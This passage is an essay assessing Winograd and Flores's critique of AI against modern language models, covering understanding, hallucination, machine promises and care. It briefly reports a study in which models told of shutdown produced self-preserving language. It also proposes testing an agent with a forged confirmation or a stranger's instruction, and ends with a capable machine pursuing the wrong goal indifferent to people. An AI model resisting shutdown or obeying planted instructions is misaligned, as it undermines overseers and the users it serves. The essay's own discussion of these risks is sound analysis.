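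Wright defines understanding as processing information broadly as brains do when people understand something. By this definition, he credits language models with "key elements" of understanding, though not all of them. One model could name Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify her son when given her name.

In Winograd and Flores's example, the person who mentioned the eggplant knew what the word "water" referred to and where to find some, but he missed, or ignored, why his companion was asking. Connecting the word "apple" to apples therefore doesn't answer their example. The models' success in fitting answers to people's purposes is better evidence against Winograd and Flores, and Wright could add it to his case. Wright doesn't discuss commitment.

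The blogger Scott Alexander made a simpler argument against the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models. Marcus's *What does it mean when an AI fails?* summarises it as saying that he keeps making fun of the models and they keep getting better. Marcus accepts this, within limits. It is a good reason not to treat current errors as permanent limits. Soon after ChatGPT's release, a reader of the essayist Freddie deBoer tried a new schema on it, about a ball that broke a table because "it" was made of steel, or of Styrofoam. ChatGPT chose the ball both times, although "it" means the table in the Styrofoam version. That was a fair criticism of ChatGPT at the time, but it is weak evidence about models released years later.

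### Success without understanding

Researchers have been divided over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, which Mitchell and Krakauer cite, 51 per cent thought it could and 49 per cent disagreed.

deBoer argues in *ChatGPT and Winograd's Dilemma* that passing Winograd's test shows little about whether ChatGPT understands language, because ChatGPT works by association and has no place where a theory of the world "resides". The network that Li's team trained to predict Othello moves is a small-scale counterexample, because the training gave it a usable record of the board. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad also denies that ChatGPT understands, but he adds in *Language writ large* that nobody understands how it does what it does. He suspects that its words get their connection to things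 from people, who learned many of those words by seeing and touching what they refer to.

If fluent conversation isn't enough to show that a machine understands language, critics need to say what would be enough, or where the machine should fail. Critics have predicted such failures in two recent arguments, which can therefore be tested.

### Know-how that nobody writes down

The computer scientist Peter Denning and Rousse published the first in Communications of the ACM in 2024. They argue that language models can only draw inferences from existing text. People are largely unaware of their tacit knowledge, the know-how they use without being able to state it, and so can't write about it. Denning and Rousse conclude that it "seems unlikely" that a model could infer this knowledge. They point out that after 40 years, Lenat's Cyc project had collected 25 million common-sense facts without acquiring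 common sense.

But text can reveal things its writers never state, as descriptions of floods do, including rules they couldn't state if asked. English speakers write "a big old red barn" and not "a red old big barn", though few could give the rule. The argument is stronger for know-how that people don't use when they write, such as how hard to press when feeling for a swollen gland.

Denning and Rousse also describe a stage of training that they overlook in their argument. In this stage, a second network learns to predict the scores people give a model's answers and then guides the model's further training. A rater can recognise a tactless answer without being able to say what makes it tactless, so each score passes on a little of the rater's tacit judgement.

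One could test the argument with written cases that experienced nurses judge better than beginners do, for reasons the experienced nurses can't explain. A model that matched them on new cases would be evidence against Denning and Rousse, while a model that stayed at the beginners' level however much text it was trained on would support their argument. The Remote Labor Index already gives some evidence against a broad version of their claim. Freelance work depends on a trade's unwritten standards, and the best agent now meets them on about two projects in five.

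### Are hallucinations part of the design?

The second argument concerns hallucinations, fluent statements that nothing supports. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) attribute them to the transformer itself, while engineers usually attribute them to gaps in the data or imperfect training. Drawing on Heidegger, they argue that people's understanding is grounded in time, mood and care, while a transformer relates words only to other words. For example, a model may be told that Aristotle learned from Galileo and asked how this shaped his philosophy. It may describe the influence even if it can give the right dates when asked for them, whereas a person who knows the dates sees that the story is impossible.

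Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that newer models are less likely to make this mistake, but attribute the improvement to "scaffolding", such as further training and looking facts up, which they say hides the flaw without removing it. They call the flaw permanent mainly because a transformer must always continue the text and can never abstain. But "I don't know" is also a continuation, and training determines how probable it is. They also recommend research into training that rewards models for abstaining. If such training worked, the flaw would not be a permanent result of the architecture.

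Their evidence is thin. They give seven examples from GPT-4, each matched to a theme in Heidegger. In one, the flashlight is in the drawer and the batteries are on the shelf, but GPT-4 puts the flashlight on the shelf. They print one output per prompt and don't report how often GPT-4 answered correctly. They also told twelve models that they were about to be shut down. Ten produced more language about preserving themselves when a fictional history came before the announcement. But a longer story gives any text predictor more to continue, whether or not Heidegger is right.

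The useful part of their account is its prediction that errors will cluster where an answer depends on things like the order of events, a mood or the use of an object. Researchers could compare error rates on such questions with those on other questions that are equally hard for people and equally rare in training text. They could test models without the scaffolding, as Ackermann and Emanuilov suggest, so that nobody could attribute a good result to it. Similar error rates would count against the account.

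Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, also consider hallucination intrinsic, but they argue without Heidegger. Let h be a person's situation, including what they know and want to find out. P_human(h) is the set of statements that an ideally careful reader could draw from reliable sources in that situation, and P_AI(h) is the set that the model's answer conveys. The answer is free of hallucination if

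P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that everything it conveys is something the careful reader could have concluded. A lucky guess counts as a hallucination even if it is true.

People in different situations can type the same prompt. Floridi and colleagues show that an answer is safe in all of them only if every statement it makes belongs to P_human(h) for each situation. Suppose a thirsty guest and a chemist both ask whether there is water in the refrigerator. The answer "only what's in the eggplant" works for both, whereas a bare "yes" would mislead the guest and a bare "no" would mislead the chemist.

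They trace hallucination to the model's lack of direct access to the world, which it knows only through what people have written. That explains why errors are always possible, but a person answering from books is in much the same position. The possibility of error can't show that a machine fails to understand, since Winograd and Flores expected people to misunderstand each other too. A model would provide evidence against a built-in limit if it kept to supported statements across open-ended questions and asked for clarification when a prompt was ambiguous, such as what the water is for when someone asks whether there is any in the refrigerator.

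## Can a machine make a commitment, or care about what it says?

On Winograd and Flores's account, a language model that could not commit itself to other people would fall short even if it never made an unsupported statement. Today, most people who think the book has been vindicated rely on this premise.

### Requests, promises and the Coordinator

Winograd and Flores described a cycle they called the conversation for action. It starts when one person asks another for something, and the two share some idea of what would count as doing it. The other person can promise, decline or make a counteroffer. Someone who promises then does the work and reports that it is finished. The cycle ends only when the person who asked accepts the result. Until then the promise stays open, and anyone who backs out owes the other an explanation.

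People often go through these steps without naming them. A customer asks for coffee, the barista nods, and the customer accepts the coffee by drinking it. The nod is a promise because it entitles the customer to expect coffee, and to complain if none arrives.

Winograd and Flores built the cycle into the Coordinator, their email program for offices. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov explains in Boston Review (2024) that users labelled each message as a request, a promise and so on, which let them track their commitments to one another. In keeping with the book's argument, the program recorded the commitments people made without interpreting their messages. Winograd's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists consulting work from 1987 to 1996 for Action Technologies, the company that sold the Coordinator.

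Some critics thought the program strengthened managers' control. In the 1990s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that making people label their messages disciplined them in a way that suited the organisation. She and Winograd were still discussing that debate in October 2025, at the Stanford event *Generative Frictions*.

A language model could now apply the labels automatically. But someone who writes "I'll see what I can do" may not have promised anything, and software that labels the message a promise creates an expectation the writer never agreed to.

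### Booking a trip

Suppose Ana, in Boston, asks an AI agent for a flight to Lisbon on Friday for under $600. The agent can ask whether she has luggage. If Friday's cheapest fare is $640, it can make a counteroffer of a Saturday flight for $560. It can tell her it will book by six o'clock, buy the ticket and send the confirmation. The agent can produce every move in the cycle except accepting the result, which only Ana can do.

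A human travel agent who booked the wrong Friday would owe Ana an explanation and probably money, and might lose her as a customer. The software agent can apologise and try to rebook, but it has no money to refund and loses nothing if she stops using it, so she has to turn to the company that runs it.

Buying the ticket also starts a second cycle, between Ana and the airline. US state laws modelled on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 allow two automated programs to form a contract even if nobody reviews the transaction. A machine's output can therefore create an obligation, but it falls on Ana and the airline.

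A Canadian tribunal dealt with a failure of this kind in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, called that "a remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

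The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it had carelessly given false information to a customer who reasonably relied on it. The tribunal treated the chatbot's words as the airline's own statement and did not find that the chatbot had promised anything. The ruling fits Winograd and Flores's view of who is responsible at present, but it can't show that software could never be responsible, because legislatures decide who has legal standing and have given it to companies.

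### What a promise requires

Denning and Rousse argue in Communications of the ACM that machines cannot make commitments. In their view, a promise is an event in a relationship and guides what the speaker does afterwards, so predicting the words of a promise is not the same as making one. They think a promise requires the common sense to grasp what people are concerned about, a bodily presence to carry out future actions, and the emotions that make a broken promise matter, and that a language model has none of these.

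The distinction between words and promises is sound. An actor who says "I'll marry you" on stage has promised nothing, but could become engaged by saying the same words in the same voice at home. The difference lies in the circumstances, including whether the listener may rely on the words and can hold the speaker to them. So the fact that a model produces its words by prediction doesn't settle whether they can ever amount to a promise.

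Ana's agent also weakens the point about bodies, since it can buy a ticket without having a body. The remaining points concern common sense and emotion, and models have gained a good deal of common sense. Denning and Rousse waver about how permanent the obstacle is. They write that language models "cannot yet" take part in promising, and a few lines later that the models cannot make any commitments at all.

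Their evidence for the stronger claim, that people blame a model's designers when it causes damage, is weak. Someone can be able to make a commitment even if others are held responsible for their failures. A restaurant is responsible for its waiters' mistakes, for example, but waiters can still make promises.

Critics can go further and treat commitment as a role. A company has no body and feels nothing when it breaks a contract, yet it can make promises because it has assets and a reputation and can be sued. Someone could give an AI agent a deposit for compensating customers and a public record of the promises it had kept. If the AI agent were reliable, customers would have most of what they want from a travel agent's promise.

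Defenders of the book can answer that a company's promises depend on the people inside it, who fear for their jobs or reputations. An agent with a deposit has no such people unless we count its owners, in which case the promise is theirs. This is a good answer for present systems, but it concedes that an organisation can make a promise without feeling anything itself.

Philosophers of language have reached a similar position on statements of fact. In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argue that a speaker can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people it deals with can penalize it. They think models trained to be accurate may meet the first condition but fail the second. A user can complain about a false answer, but the complaint does not penalize the model. In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022)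 suggest that artificial speakers typically act as proxies, performing speech acts for the people behind them. The Air Canada ruling fits that description well.

On both accounts, the obstacle to machine commitment lies mostly in how people and machines deal with each other. This is close to the book's own view of language, but institutions can change, so the obstacle is less permanent than Winograd and Flores suggested.

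### Morozov's charge and Winograd's answer

Morozov criticized the book for a different reason. He thinks AI researchers have always treated intelligence as the pursuit of fixed goals, a habit he traces to the military and corporate offices that paid for the early research. In his view, Winograd and Flores rejected AI but kept this habit, because the Coordinator still helped people solve problems and reach defined goals.

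Morozov's alternative comes from Hans Otto Storm, an engineer and novelist. Storm imagined a Stone Age man strolling through a field with no particular purpose until he notices a stone that would make a spearhead, and his project begins there. Morozov calls this openness to new purposes "ecological reason". He argues that a machine asked to exercise it would be like a machine taking a Rorschach inkblot test. It could produce answers, but they would be hollow because it has no life in which the images could mean anything.

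Winograd replied in the same Boston Review forum, *The AI We Deserve*. He said Morozov had missed the point of the Coordinator, which was to encourage people to be explicit about their commitments, even if its sellers had advertised efficiency. He was also unimpressed by the wanderer. He wrote that Morozov's contrast between efficiency and play left out human care, and that "care is not a form of intelligence". He quoted the philosopher John Haugeland: "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." He thought this was as true of language models as of symbolic AI.

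In his rejoinder, Morozov denied leaving out care. He wrote that Storm's wanderer does have projects and problems, and that people's concerns shape what they see in a stone. He agreed that care isn't a form of intelligence but thought the two were inseparable in practice. He wanted a project outside AI, rather than more playful AI, and the project would use some of AI's technologies to help people find more things meaningful.

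Winograd's answer doesn't fully meet the charge. A request in the cycle sets out what would count as success before any work starts. If Ana looks at the fares and realises that she would rather have her friend visit her, the cycle records that she withdrew her request, but not that she discovered what she wanted. But the charge does little to help anyone who thinks machines can commit themselves, because machines may be unable to promise even if promising is too narrow a model of human life.

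### Is "machines cannot care" a finding?

Haugeland made his remark in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), as slides from the Topos Institute (2025) note, so the appeal to care predates both Winograd and Flores's book and ChatGPT. But its defenders assert it more often than they test it. Denning and Rousse describe care as distinguishing what matters from what doesn't, and as taking a stand and keeping to it over time, then write that machines "do not and cannot care."

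Software already does some of what the critique describes. An agent can pick out the urgent message in a full inbox and refuse to send a customer's data to a stranger. Defenders of the critique must reply that nothing matters to the software itself, usually because it has no body and cannot die. Shakeri also argues this, as do Bishop and Nasuto. But although bodies and mortality explain how animals came to care, this doesn't show that caring couldn't arise in some other way.

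These writers are also not independent sources. In his newsletter, Without Why, Rousse says his 2026 "care manifesto" builds on conversations and collaborations with Winograd, Flores, Denning and others.

*Desire homuncularism* offers a more testable approach, which considers how easily someone could satisfy a system's goals without changing the world. False numbers in a spreadsheet might satisfy a corporation that pursued only profit. Fooling a volunteer club would require fooling each of its members, who have different motives. The essay uses this contrast to help explain why people deny that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, truly cares. On this approach, care comes in degrees, and an artificial system could care more than AlphaGo does.

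Researchers could test this on a booking agent. After the agent told Ana it would get her to Lisbon, they could send it a forged confirmation, or a stranger's instruction to drop the task. An agent that accepted the forgery would be tracking only whether a booking was on record, while one that checked with the airline would be tracking whether Ana could fly. Passing this test would not prove that the agent cared about the trip. But if no behaviour could count as evidence of care, "machines cannot care" is a matter of definition, and progress in AI has neither confirmed nor refuted it.

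A machine's indifference does not by itself justify keeping it out of life-and-death decisions, although Epoché Magazine (2023) cites Haugeland's remark as a reason not to trust software with them. People sensibly trust a smoke alarm with their lives, though it is indifferent to whether anyone burns, because it works and its maker is answerable for it. Indifference is a reason to keep someone responsible for what the machine does.

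### From what computers cannot do to what they do not care about

Winograd has discussed the book's themes repeatedly since ChatGPT appeared. The Gradient's *Terry Winograd* (2023), an early example, is a 90-minute podcast interview on AI, language and cognition. By the time of the Boston Review reply in December 2024, care had become his main theme.

In spring 2025 he gave a talk at Berkeley called "What Computers Can (and Still Can't) Do". According to the newsletter Sendfull, whose author attended, he returned to the 1986 book in light of language models and quoted Haugeland again in the discussion. SSIR's announcement of a session that May, *How Do We Stay Human in the Age of AI?* (2025), said he would examine how the book's "anti-representational arguments" had held up. It described symbolic AI as "bound to fail", but said that today's AI achieves "remarkable successes" while its methods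 "remain fundamentally disconnected from human concerns and meaning".

Winograd (2025) shows the change most clearly in the slides for *What's up with AI*, a talk he gave at the Topos Institute that October. One slide lists ten possible differences between people and computers, including consciousness, intelligence, understanding and meaning, and the next slide repeats the list with "Care" added.

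Winograd hasn't withdrawn the old conclusion. In his abstract for a Stanford seminar in February 2026, he writes that language models have "no real understanding or intention", but that they can still be useful if people always provide "the foundation of care". The abstract survives in a forwarded message from Jellinek (2026), *HCI Seminar 2/20, Terry Winograd, Stanford, What's up with AI?*.

The support for that conclusion has changed. The argument about representation was a reason to expect programs to fail, but the argument about care is not, because an agent could book every trip correctly without caring about any of them.

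The appeal to care also supports the claim that models don't understand only if understanding depends on care. Rousse ties the two closely. Without Why's *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* describes human intelligence as "grounded in and oriented by what we care about". If understanding also depends on care, the appeal helps explain the book's premise about commitment: people can hold a speaker to a promise because breaking it would matter to the speaker. But if care is separate from intelligence, as Winograd told Morozov, a machine might fully understand a request and be indifferent to it, and his claim that models don't understand would need a separate argument. The appeal to care extends the book's argument about commitment but replaces its argument about representation.

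It also changes the practical advice. Winograd told The Almanac, a local newspaper, that people should not use AI "in those cases where human care is really what matters". His Topos slides include a parent's account of Grem, a cuddly toy with a built-in chatbot. Four-year-old Emma told Grem she loved it, and it answered that it loved her too. Emma took this as a commitment and told her mother that Grem would always be there for her, though it isn't clear that anyone had made one.

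### Values, and the present against the future

Winograd is sceptical of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. In the Topos slides, he calls it naive to assume that there are general "human values" that people can put into words. He warns that talk of values tempts people to think they can state what matters once and for all and then optimise for it. He prefers an incremental approach with "guardrails" that shape particular kinds of response. In his earlier Boston Review reply, he said, following the anthropologist Arturo Escobar, that conventional technology design favours a single world view centred on efficiency and growth.

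This objection applies the book's premise about background to a new setting, and it is strong against any written list of values. It is weaker against training on people's ratings, which needs no list. But developers still combine the raters' judgements into one score, and raters who share a culture may reward answers that people elsewhere would find wrong. Guardrails have the same problem, since somebody has to decide what they rule out.

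He also thinks that arguments between AI's "boosters" and "doomers" distract people from harms already under way, including inequality, surveillance, the loss of trust in institutions, the displacement of human relationships and the abandonment of responsibility. As an example of a failed forecast, he shows one attributed to Minsky in 1970, that machines would reach the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. "The only time we have is the meantime," he told The Almanac. He fears "the hollowing out of humanness", in which people become like machines because they are used to dealing with them. The book called the wider process "ontological design", which Rousse explains as the way people invent technologies that then reshape them.

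Minsky's mistake is a good reason to distrust predicted dates, but it doesn't justify dismissing what he feared, and Winograd is poorly placed to use it that way because the book he co-wrote underestimated machine translation. His other reason is that machines "don't have armies" and take over only what people let them, but people are giving agents their passwords and bank cards because it is convenient. A machine that doesn't give a damn is not much comfort either. Those who worry about long-term risk need only imagine a capable machine that pursues the wrong goal and is indifferent to what happens to people, even if it doesn't hate them. If that happened because people had stopped checking what their machines did, it would begin with the abandonment of responsibility that Winograd already counts among the present harms.
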